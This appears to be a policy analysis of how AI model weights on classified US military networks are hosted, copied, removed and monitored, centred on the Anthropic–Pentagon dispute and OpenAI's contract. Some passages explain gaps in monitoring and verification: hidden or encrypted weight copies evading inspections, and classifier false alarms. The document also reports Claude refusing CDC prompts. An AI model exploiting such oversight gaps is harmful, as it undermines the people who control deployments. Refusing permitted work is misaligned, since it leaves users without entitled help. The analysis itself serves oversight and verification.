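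On a supercomputer, the weights would normally sit in a large file system that thousands of processors can read. The laboratory's administrators control this file system and can copy anything in it. They can stop ordinary users from opening the weights file, but a research laboratory may want some of its scientists to open it, for example to study the model or train it further. This option gives the developer the least control of the three, but it might be the easiest to inspect, because a supercomputer is one machine in one known building and its scheduling software usually logs every job.

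The choice of host also affects who could answer an inspector's questions. For a classified region, the inspector would have to ask a company, which might say that its contract forbids it to answer. For the other two hosts, the government would have most of the answers.

### Replacing a model

A deployed Claude model can only be replaced, not patched, so the cloud provider and the Pentagon have to test every update as a new model. An inspector can treat each update as a new delivery with its own release record, test results and approval.

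The old and new models are probably both on the network for a while. A sensible administrator keeps the old version until the new one has proved reliable, in case they need to switch back. Some users may need the old version for longer because they have tuned their prompts and software to it. An inspector who found both versions would therefore have no reason to suspect anything, but would want to know which one each system was using.

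Switching to a different developer takes longer. On 17 March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Michael said the transition was roughly two-thirds complete in June and about 90% complete in September. The BBC reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

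The whole process took about seven months, even though the Pentagon had urgent orders and several willing suppliers. Copying the new weights could have taken very little of that time. The process was difficult because Claude was built into several systems, according to a summary of the BBC's report in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). Each of those systems had to work with a new model, and somebody had to check that it did.

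Developers now release new models every few months. If testing and integration take about as long, the models on a classified network will tend to be at least one version behind the public ones, which matters when estimating what the network can do. The delay is a matter of policy, so a government in a hurry could shorten it by testing less.

### Removing a model

The removal of Claude is the best public example of a government trying to take a frontier model off its networks. The main order, a memo from the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set a 180-day deadline for removal. The California court dates the memo to 5 March 2026, but CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates it to 6 March.

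Under the memo, only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. A component that wanted an exemption also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Officials were to give priority to systems supporting critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). This does not show that Claude was in the nuclear systems, because a cautious official would list them first whether it was there or not.

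Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) describes a second memo from Davies, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September. The second memo was almost identical to the first but no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply chain risk. This was probably because the California court had issued a preliminary injunction against one of the risk designations a week earlier.

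The Pentagon appears to have kept closer to its schedule than some of the October coverage suggested. 정 reports that the removal ran about two months behind a plan to finish by the end of August, but the BBC's report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude came about five weeks after that date, and less than a week after the deadline in the April memo. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reprints the BBC story, so the two articles count as one piece of evidence.

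The order was slow to reach the people who had to carry it out. The Air Force issued its own version on 21 May. The Air Force Research Laboratory wrote to its contractors on 9 July, asking them to report any use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. This gave some contractors less than two months to remove the products, although the laboratory had apparently told others earlier.

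Verification relied mostly on contractors' own reports. The March memo required them to certify full compliance by the deadline, and they reported through an online form hosted by Microsoft. A contractor could answer honestly and still be wrong, because software companies build on one another's products and a firm may not know that a tool it bought from one supplier calls a model from another. The Star quotes a warning that contractors might struggle to make sure their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic.

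In these orders, "remove" can mean several things, including cancelling a subscription or deleting a piece of code, neither of which necessarily affects a weights file on a classified server. The published parts of the Pentagon's order concern products and services. They do not mention backups or require anyone to count copies, though the Pentagon may have given its hosts more detailed instructions in non-public documents.

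To remove the weights, an administrator would have to disconnect the software that calls the model, stop the servers to clear the copies in their memory, and delete the stored files, then do the same in every region and test environment. Copies could also remain in backups and on any old drives that an engineer had taken out of a server and put in a safe. On many storage systems, deleting a file only marks the space as free and leaves the data there until something overwrites it. To be sure the weights are gone, the administrator has to overwrite the drive, destroy the key if the drive is encrypted, or destroy the drive itself.

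An administrator who has done all of this can sign a certificate. It has some value because the signer can be punished if it is false, and because it gives a later investigator somewhere to start. But it records only what the signer did to the copies they knew about.

Inspecting a network could not establish that no other copies of the weights exist. A search for files with a matching hash will find exact copies, but it will miss any that have been compressed, encrypted or split into pieces. A search for very large files would do better, but a classified cloud presumably has many of them. Neither search can find copies on a drive that is not plugged in. The reliability of a log that shows no copying depends on the people who keep it, who are often the people under inspection.

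The Pentagon also had a reason to keep a copy. Breaking Defense pointed out in July that a judge could require agencies to undo much of the removal. The Washington appeals court did not decide Anthropic's challenge until late September, and Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in November. An official who thought Claude might come back could reasonably have left a backup in place. There is no public evidence that anyone did so, or that the backups are gone.

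### How small a frontier model is

The size of a model's weights file shows how hard it would be to count copies. A model with one trillion parameters, which here means the same as weights, takes up about 1 terabyte if the host stores each one in 8 bits (one byte).

The figure of one trillion parameters is an assumption, because the leading American developers do not publish the size of their models. The figure is realistic because Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about that many parameters. Its files take up roughly 1 terabyte. A model five times as large would need five times the space, but the conclusions below would change little.

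A one-terabyte model fits on a portable drive about the size of a bank card. The largest data center drives hold more than 100 terabytes, enough for 100 versions of the model.

Moving the file is quick as well. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second can send a terabyte (8 trillion bits) in a little over 13 minutes. The links between servers in a modern AI cluster often run at 400 gigabits a second, which would take 20 seconds. Even a slow office connection of 1 gigabit a second would take only about two and a quarter hours. Real transfers are somewhat slower because of drive speeds and software overhead.

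To run at a useful speed, the model has to fit in the accelerators' memory. A standard AI server has eight accelerators. With 192 gigabytes each, they have 1,536 gigabytes in total, enough to hold the weights and leave about 500 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. The table compares some accelerators on sale since 2022.

| Accelerator | Memory each | Memory in a server of eight | Does a 1-terabyte model fit? |
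|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 640 GB | No, it needs two servers |
| Nvidia H200 | 141 GB | 1,128 GB | Yes, with little room to spare |
| Nvidia B200 | 180 GB | 1,440 GB | Yes |
| AMD MI300X | 192 GB | 1,536 GB | Yes |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 2,304 GB | Yes, twice |

The figure of 192 gigabytes is therefore realistic for recent hardware and already low for the newest. The host can also shrink the model by storing each parameter in 4 bits, with some loss of quality. The file is then half a terabyte, and the model runs on four 192-gigabyte accelerators. The smaller file would have a different hash from the one the developer delivered, even though nobody had retrained the model.

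Suppose a cloud company offers this model from three regions, with four servers in each. Every region keeps a master copy and a backup, and every server keeps a copy on its own drive so that it can restart quickly. That makes 18 copies on disk. While running, the servers hold another 12 in memory, and that number varies with demand. In ordinary operation, all of these copies could come from one delivery under one authorization.

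An agreement that limited the number of copies would first have to define a copy. If every file counted, the host would break the limit whenever it made a backup. Counting the copies that can run at once would be more practical, because that number depends on hardware that is expensive and hard to hide. A site with 80 accelerators of 192 gigabytes could run at most ten copies of the model at 8 bits, or 20 at 4 bits. Ordinary processors with enough memory can also run such a model, but slowly, so they would add little to the total.

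However, inspectors cannot detect stored copies of a model by counting accelerators. Someone who kept a copy on one drive could delete the model from every server, pass an inspection of the whole site and have the model running again the same day.

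## What the developer can see and change after handover

Once Claude is running on a classified Pentagon network, Anthropic cannot see users' prompts, change the model, or switch it off. Anthropic has told two federal courts this, and the government no longer disputes it. OpenAI, by contrast, says it runs safety filters for its own models inside the classified cloud and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military.

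There is therefore good evidence that Claude's developer cannot audit classified deployments, meaning it cannot check from records what users did with the model. OpenAI says it can audit classified deployments of its own models, but the government has blacked out the section of the contract that might confirm this.

### Claude Gov

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions. Separate safeguards monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Customers also agree to a usage policy that prohibits certain uses.

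Claude Gov has a much weaker version of the real-time safeguards. A monitor records risk scores for prompts, but it cannot block a prompt or affect the model's answer. Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Its control over the model's behaviour ends when it finishes training the model, before handover.

The monitor's scores never reach the developer. The host or the Pentagon can presumably read them and could use them to spot misuse by its own people, but the court did not say who has access to the scores or whether anyone reviews them.

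The risk scores could be useful to an inspector, because a government that would never hand over its prompts might agree to hand over the scores. If the monitor scores every prompt, the list of scores would also show how heavily people used the model, and perhaps when.

But to interpret the scores, an inspector would have to know what the monitor counts as risky and try it on sample prompts. A monitor built to catch requests for help with biological weapons might give very low scores to the prompts of an analyst working through a list of American citizens. The government or its host also controls the machines that hold the log, so an inspector would need some reason to believe that nobody had edited it.

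Anthropic can answer only one of the inspector's four questions with much confidence, the one about identity, because it knows which model it delivered. It cannot count the copies without access to the machines. It would learn that a contractor had retrained the weights only if somebody told it.

### The Ramasamy declaration

Nearly all these facts about Claude Gov come from one witness, Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic's chief science officer also gave a declaration, but the California court cited Ramasamy's for almost everything about access, prompts and the monitor.

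At least two versions of it exist. Anthropic filed one with its first motion on 9 March 2026. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* points to a copy on RECAP, a free archive of federal court records. The court's August order cites document 166-4 on the same docket. That document covers events in April, so it must be a later version, and it is the one to use for checking the court's findings.

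*Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) quotes Ramasamy as writing that Anthropic has no back door or "remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to modify it. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company claimed before the appeals court in Washington in April that it had no visibility into its technology, and no technical ability to control it, once the Pentagon had deployed it.

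Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying that it could not alter the model after handover, because the Pentagon was calling the company a potential saboteur. Its executive made that claim in a lawsuit that depended partly on whether it was true, so his account would be weak evidence by itself.

The government's response makes Ramasamy's account much more credible, because the Pentagon knew its own networks and had a strong motive to contradict him. On 17 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, declared it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off around a military operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". Michael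 had also mentioned an audit of existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government never claimed that the audit had found any.

The simplest explanation for why the government dropped the point is that Ramasamy was right. The government may have had other reasons, such as not wanting to describe secret systems in a public case, though courts can take such evidence under seal.

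The findings were undisputed, but the judge relied on what the parties submitted, and nobody independent examined the network. The findings also concern Anthropic's technical access and do not establish whether the Pentagon ever invited a security-cleared Anthropic employee to look at a screen.

### OpenAI's safety stack

OpenAI published its design on 28 February 2026, the day after it reached its agreement with the Pentagon. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the models run only in the cloud and not on "edge" devices, which are machines in the field, such as drones. OpenAI runs what it calls a safety stack around the models, including classifiers that it can update. Classifiers are programs that sort text into categories such as allowed and forbidden. Engineers with clearances help the government use the system, and safety researchers with clearances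 are "in the loop".

OpenAI wrote that all this would let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon was respecting three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It criticised other developers for reducing their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies, which was a fair description of Claude Gov.

If the design works as OpenAI describes, the company can see far more than Anthropic could. But OpenAI wrote the post within a day of the agreement, largely in the future tense, and left out most of what an auditor would want to know.

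The classifiers and their results would presumably stay on the air-gapped network, which OpenAI's head office cannot reach over the internet. "OpenAI can verify" would then mean that a few OpenAI employees with clearances can verify. Those employees could not lawfully describe a classified prompt to most of their colleagues, let alone to a foreign inspector. It is also unclear whether being "in the loop" means, for example, reading flagged prompts every morning or attending a meeting once a month.

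A new classifier has to cross the air gap just as new weights do, and the Pentagon may well insist on testing it. OpenAI wrote that it keeps "full discretion" over the safety stack, but did not say whether the Pentagon can delay or refuse updates to it.

Classifiers also make mistakes, and when violations are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose users send a million prompts a day and 100 of them break the rules. A very good classifier might catch 99 of the 100 and wrongly flag one in a thousand permitted prompts. It would flag about 1,100 prompts a day, of which 99 would be real violations. Someone with a clearance would have to read them all, with enough context to identify the real violations.

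Mass surveillance is especially hard to recognise from a single prompt. A request to summarise one person's travel records might belong to a lawful investigation or be one of thousands in a programme that covers a whole city. To tell the difference, OpenAI would have to look for patterns across many prompts and know who was sending them. On 2 March, OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had agreed not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, use the service without a new agreement. A filter that reads only the text of a prompt could not confirm that the Pentagon was complying, because it would not identify the sender.

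It is also puzzling that the Pentagon accepted this arrangement. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department, according to the California court. Three days later the Pentagon agreed to a system in which, by OpenAI's account, the supplier has full discretion over filters that could presumably stop a military user's request. The filters may block only things the Pentagon does not want to do, or they may only record, as the monitor on Claude Gov does. Or the Pentagon may accept the arrangement because it can always switch to another supplier's model.

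OpenAI's account probably doesn't cover every copy of its models on classified networks. Microsoft had approval to offer OpenAI's models in its secret and top secret clouds about a year before OpenAI's February 2026 agreement. OpenAI wrote that it had held back from a classified contract because its safeguards were not ready, but it did not mention Microsoft's service. An inspector who found that OpenAI can audit the deployment agreed in February 2026 would therefore learn little about Microsoft's older one.

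OpenAI had as much reason to emphasise its control as Anthropic had to emphasise its lack of it. OpenAI had just taken a deal that Anthropic had lost by insisting on limits. Filings listed by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse show that some OpenAI employees backed Anthropic in court. Unlike Ramasamy's declaration, OpenAI's blog post had no opposing party to challenge it.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had attacked the deal the day before the post, in an internal memo that later leaked. He called the safety layer that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". Amodei had negotiated with the same officials for months and knew what they were likely to concede. But he had also just lost the business to OpenAI, so his opinion warrants as much skepticism as OpenAI's.

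### The redacted oversight section

The contract would be better evidence than either company's opinion, and part of it is public. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, published in September 2026, draws on more than 400 pages obtained through the outlet's Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. They include a 27 February amendment to OpenAI's contract.

The amendment confirms one part of OpenAI's description, that company engineers are to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world. An engineer who helps a command build a tool will learn a good deal about what that command wants from it. But a handful of engineers would see only a sample of the use, and their job under the amendment is to help the customer.

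The amendment also has a section headed "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. Going by the heading, the section could describe how OpenAI monitors the Pentagon's use, which would fit OpenAI's account, but it could equally describe how the Pentagon supervises the software or how officials supervise OpenAI's engineers. Anyone trying to establish whether a developer can audit a classified deployment should ask for this section first.

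The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents for Google or xAI, but those documents come from the earlier prototype contracts. OpenAI's oversight section is in its agreement to put models on classified networks. When the article appeared, the outlet was still waiting for the government to produce the equivalent agreements for Google and xAI. The section's absence from the older documents is therefore weak evidence that the two companies have no oversight.

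### Influence through new versions

In April 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit asked the two sides whether, and how, Anthropic could affect its models "before or after" it delivered them or their updates. The wording usefully separates two powers that the public argument often confused: influence over how a model behaves, which the developer exercises in training, and the ability to see what happens to the model later.

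Anthropic responded in a 96-page filing. Its main argument was that it cannot manipulate Claude after deployment on classified military networks, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The appeals court was not persuaded. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) reports the majority's reasoning that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

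A model's refusals, habits and most of its knowledge come from training. A developer that objected to a military use could train the next version to refuse it, or stop supplying new versions. Neither would affect the copies already on the network, but the Pentagon wants current models.

The developer's influence through training has limits. The Pentagon tests each version and decides when to deploy it, so it can reject a model that refuses too much and keep using the old one. Training is also imprecise, because the developer has to decide in advance which requests the model should refuse and cannot respond to a particular operation. When the commercial version of Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

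Two of the documents The Intercept obtained indicate that Pentagon officials asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model would refuse military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI responded that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contains no such provision. Even in a draft, the request makes sense only if refusals come largely from the developer's choices, which the Pentagon seems to have understood.

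The appeals court's answer is consistent with the findings in California, because Anthropic could shape what Claude would do without knowing how people were using it. A developer's training records and safety tests can therefore help an inspector understand how a model is likely to behave, provided that nobody has altered it since handover, but they contain no information about how it is used.

### What Anthropic knew about Venezuela and Iran

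Two military operations give some idea of how a developer without access to prompts learns what its model is used for. Anthropic asked a contractor about one of them, and its chief executive did not know how the model had been used in the other.

After the January 2026 raid in Venezuela, an Anthropic executive reportedly asked Palantir whether US forces had used Claude. This is evidence that Anthropic could not read the prompts or even the risk scores, because it would otherwise have had little need to ask. It also shows that Palantir, the contractor that dealt directly with the users, was the natural company to ask.

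Michael treated the question as a challenge to the military's decisions, while Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny, suggested to the appeals court that the episode reflected a misunderstanding. The California court noted that the government's record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael did not identify anything that Anthropic had done to stop the use of Claude.

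The accounts agree, however, that Anthropic did not see the use for itself. Michael described only a conversation with a vendor. His case would have been much stronger if Anthropic had seen the use directly, because that would have suggested a back door.

It is unclear how Anthropic came to suspect that Claude had been involved. An employee may have heard something from Palantir, or may have guessed, since Claude was widely used on the military's classified systems. By late February Amodei was telling the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use, so Anthropic had presumably learned enough to take a position.

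Michael listed Anthropic's question among his reasons for designating the company a supply chain risk. Other developers will have noticed, and may prefer not to ask. An international agency that hopes to rely on what developers learn informally from contractors should expect them to learn less in future.

Michael stated in his declarations that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the company's limits. If that is accurate, Anthropic would have heard about some of the most sensitive uses as they arose, but only when the Pentagon chose to call.

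An airstrike on the first day of the Iran war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to The Intercept. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether the military had used Anthropic's tools in the strike, and he said he did not know.

Amodei's answer is probably true. It is what one would expect from the head of a company that cannot see prompts, and it fits Ramasamy's declaration. But it was also convenient, because a yes would have tied the company to the deaths of children and a no might have proved false. He was not under oath, and an employee with a clearance might have known something and been unable to tell him.

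By then there was public evidence that Claude had been used in the wider campaign. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used it against Iran for purposes including "target identification", and a senior Pentagon official said that month that Anthropic products were being used in the operations there. Amodei could therefore have learned from the news that the military was using Claude in Iran, but he had no way to connect that use to a strike on a particular building.

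Even the full logs might not show whether the model contributed to a strike. An analyst could use Claude to summarise reports about a district, and days later a colleague could choose a target using that summary as one of many sources. To find out whether the model contributed, an investigator would have to trace the target back through everyone who had worked on it and compare their work with the prompts, which requires records that only the government has.

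Developers receive some information in advance. The July 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all have an information-sharing provision. The Intercept reports that it allows the companies to receive test data for military uses and briefings on operational missions and threats. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told the outlet that the companies and the Pentagon were working together far more closely than outsiders had realised. That seems right about planning. A developer that attends such briefings will know what the military hopes to do with its model, which helps with training the next one, but it will not know what analysts type into the model.

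The table shows what each party can see. "Probably" marks an inference from how such systems normally work, and the OpenAI column is based on the company's own account.

| | Anthropic (Claude Gov) | OpenAI | Host | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version delivered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number and location of copies | Probably not | Unclear | Probably, on its own machines | Probably, if it asks the host |
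| Changes to the weights after handover | No | Unclear | Probably, on its own machines | Probably, if it ordered or approved them |
| Prompts and answers | No | Perhaps some, through staff with clearances | Depends on its access rights and who holds the encryption keys | Yes |
| Results of monitoring | No | Yes, from its own classifiers | Unclear | Probably |
| What the answers were for | Only if somebody tells it | Sometimes, through engineers on site | Probably not | Yes, but often only the user and their unit |

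## Limits on use written into contracts, and who can check them

A usage policy lists what a customer promises not to do with a product. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can enforce the policy by monitoring for forbidden requests and closing accounts. Anthropic could do neither on a classified network, so its policy worked only as long as the Pentagon chose to follow it.

The promise also came partly from contractors rather than from the government itself. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's "platform partners" had agreed to the policy. Emil Michael, the under secretary, referred to Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor". But the users worked for the government. If one of them had used Claude for something forbidden, a contractor that knew nothing about it might have been in breach of its agreement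 with Anthropic.

By January 2026 the policy allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither prohibition has an obvious boundary. People could reasonably disagree about how many Americans an agency has to monitor before the surveillance is "mass", or whether a drone is autonomous if a person launches it but it picks its own target.

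### What Anthropic, the Pentagon and OpenAI wanted

Anthropic banned the use of Claude for autonomous warfare because of what it knew about the model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael by email that Claude was not yet reliable enough for this, given how serious a mistake could be.

The argument about surveillance was mainly about the law. Anthropic believed that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency can often buy Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant, but it has never had enough analysts to go through them all. A model could legally go through them all, so a contract that allowed every lawful use would allow this too.

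Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. That offer is hard to reconcile with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's accusation that the company was trying to seize a veto over military operations.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Hegseth then made this a general rule in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, which required an "any lawful use" provision in every contract through which the department buys AI services. The requirement appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". A serious argument for the policy is that the elected officials and appointees who decide how the country uses force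 answer to Congress, the courts and voters, unlike a company's executives. Amodei publicly accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon.

There is also the practical argument that an officer planning an operation around a model has to know in advance what it can be used for, and a vague prohibition makes that difficult. If every supplier had its own list, the officer would also have to remember which uses each one allowed. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, stressed in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a critical tool reserves control over lawful uses.

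This argument is good against a supplier that can interrupt an operation, but much weaker against a written promise that the supplier can neither enforce nor monitor. Anthropic's inability to enforce or monitor the ban also weakens its own position, because the ban gave it little protection beyond officials' reluctance to break a written agreement.

OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" and tied its limits to existing law. The contract language it published rules out using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The main policy, a Pentagon directive, calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons, so OpenAI's limit prohibits less than Anthropic's did. The Pentagon can rewrite its directives, although OpenAI said the contract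 refers to the rules as they stood at signing.

On 2 March OpenAI announced additional wording that rules out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance with commercially bought data. This answers much of Amodei's objection about the law. The word "intentional" leaves a gap, since an agency can collect a lot of information about Americans while surveilling foreigners.

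The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that the Pentagon agreed to it. OpenAI kept some written limits, along with the filters and cleared staff it says it has inside the network, while Anthropic ended up with no contract. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* is more critical, arguing that the deal ultimately allows anything the government considers legal. That seems fair for weapons, but it is less fair for surveillance if the 2 March wording is in the signed contract.

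Google and xAI have very probably accepted the same standard. Hegseth's memorandum required it, and Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) contrasted Anthropic, which refused, with the other model-makers. Any exceptions the two companies negotiated would be in their agreements for classified networks, which the Pentagon had not given to The Intercept by September.

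### From the ultimatum to the lawsuits

The negotiations began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. Michael and Amodei exchanged draft contract language for about three months, and the California court described their emails as respectful throughout.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners. The Pentagon might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence, and take Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one treated Anthropic as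 a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and a little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which would have covered work unrelated to defence.

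The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. Anthropic received its notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft: "I think we are very close here."

That email is awkward for the government because its sender had called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat two days earlier. The email is easier to explain if the government made the designation to pressure the company over a contract term and would have withdrawn it once the company signed.

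Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and under one of them only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either statute, so the judges had little precedent.

Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court declined to do the same, describing the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

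The appeals judges were already divided when they heard the case in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as worrying that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao as calling it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach".

### Why Anthropic won in one court and lost in the other

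On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech, denied it due process and gone beyond the statute it cited, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. She rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his powers.

On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Both laws let the government exclude a supplier that poses a supply chain risk, but they define the risk differently.

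| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| With what effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" its operation | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its operation |
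| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Won, 27 August | Lost, 25 September |

An American company with a top secret clearance is hard to describe as an adversary intent on subversion. The Pentagon's own 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The phrase "any person" plainly includes Anthropic, so the appeal depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate".

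Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, gave "manipulate" a neutral meaning, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On their reading, manipulating a product means skilfully arranging, operating or controlling it, and denying a function means declining to grant it. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks therefore does both, whatever its motives. The majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users.

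Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" took its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covered only subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view, the law did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced restrictions the government disliked. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse wrongly reports in its case summary that she argued Anthropic did fall within the definition.

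Henderson's reading seems the better one. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's definition the companies that replaced Anthropic manipulate their products too. The majority could answer that the Secretary must also find in writing that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the judges were very deferential about those findings, accepting a "clean break" because looking into each use of Claude would have brought delay and expense. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

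The two rulings can stand together because they concern different government actions under different laws. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in section 3252 but held that they did not control its own review. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work that contractors do for it, but it cannot use section 3252 to do so or bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

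The courts also disagreed about the government's motive, which the difference in wording does not explain. Lin found that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The appeals court found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

Both courts relied on the order of events. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and that the Pentagon had responded with a $200 million contract. Lin noted that Anthropic had privately refused the term for months, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute.

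The timing cannot settle this, because Amodei's final refusal was also a public statement. But Lin also had a filing in which the government argued that Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract said. If officials really feared that, signing the contract would not have removed the risk. The appeals court described a dispute about contract terms, which fits Michael's "very close" email better but makes the talk of sabotage look like an afterthought.

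On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with the California decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small sample for a forecast.

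### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The Pentagon's other concern was how often models refuse requests. Through a lawsuit for Pentagon records, The Intercept obtained an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract, numbered P00003. It requires OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates".

OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that this phrase was in the contract they signed. Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove the language, which OpenAI had rejected. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

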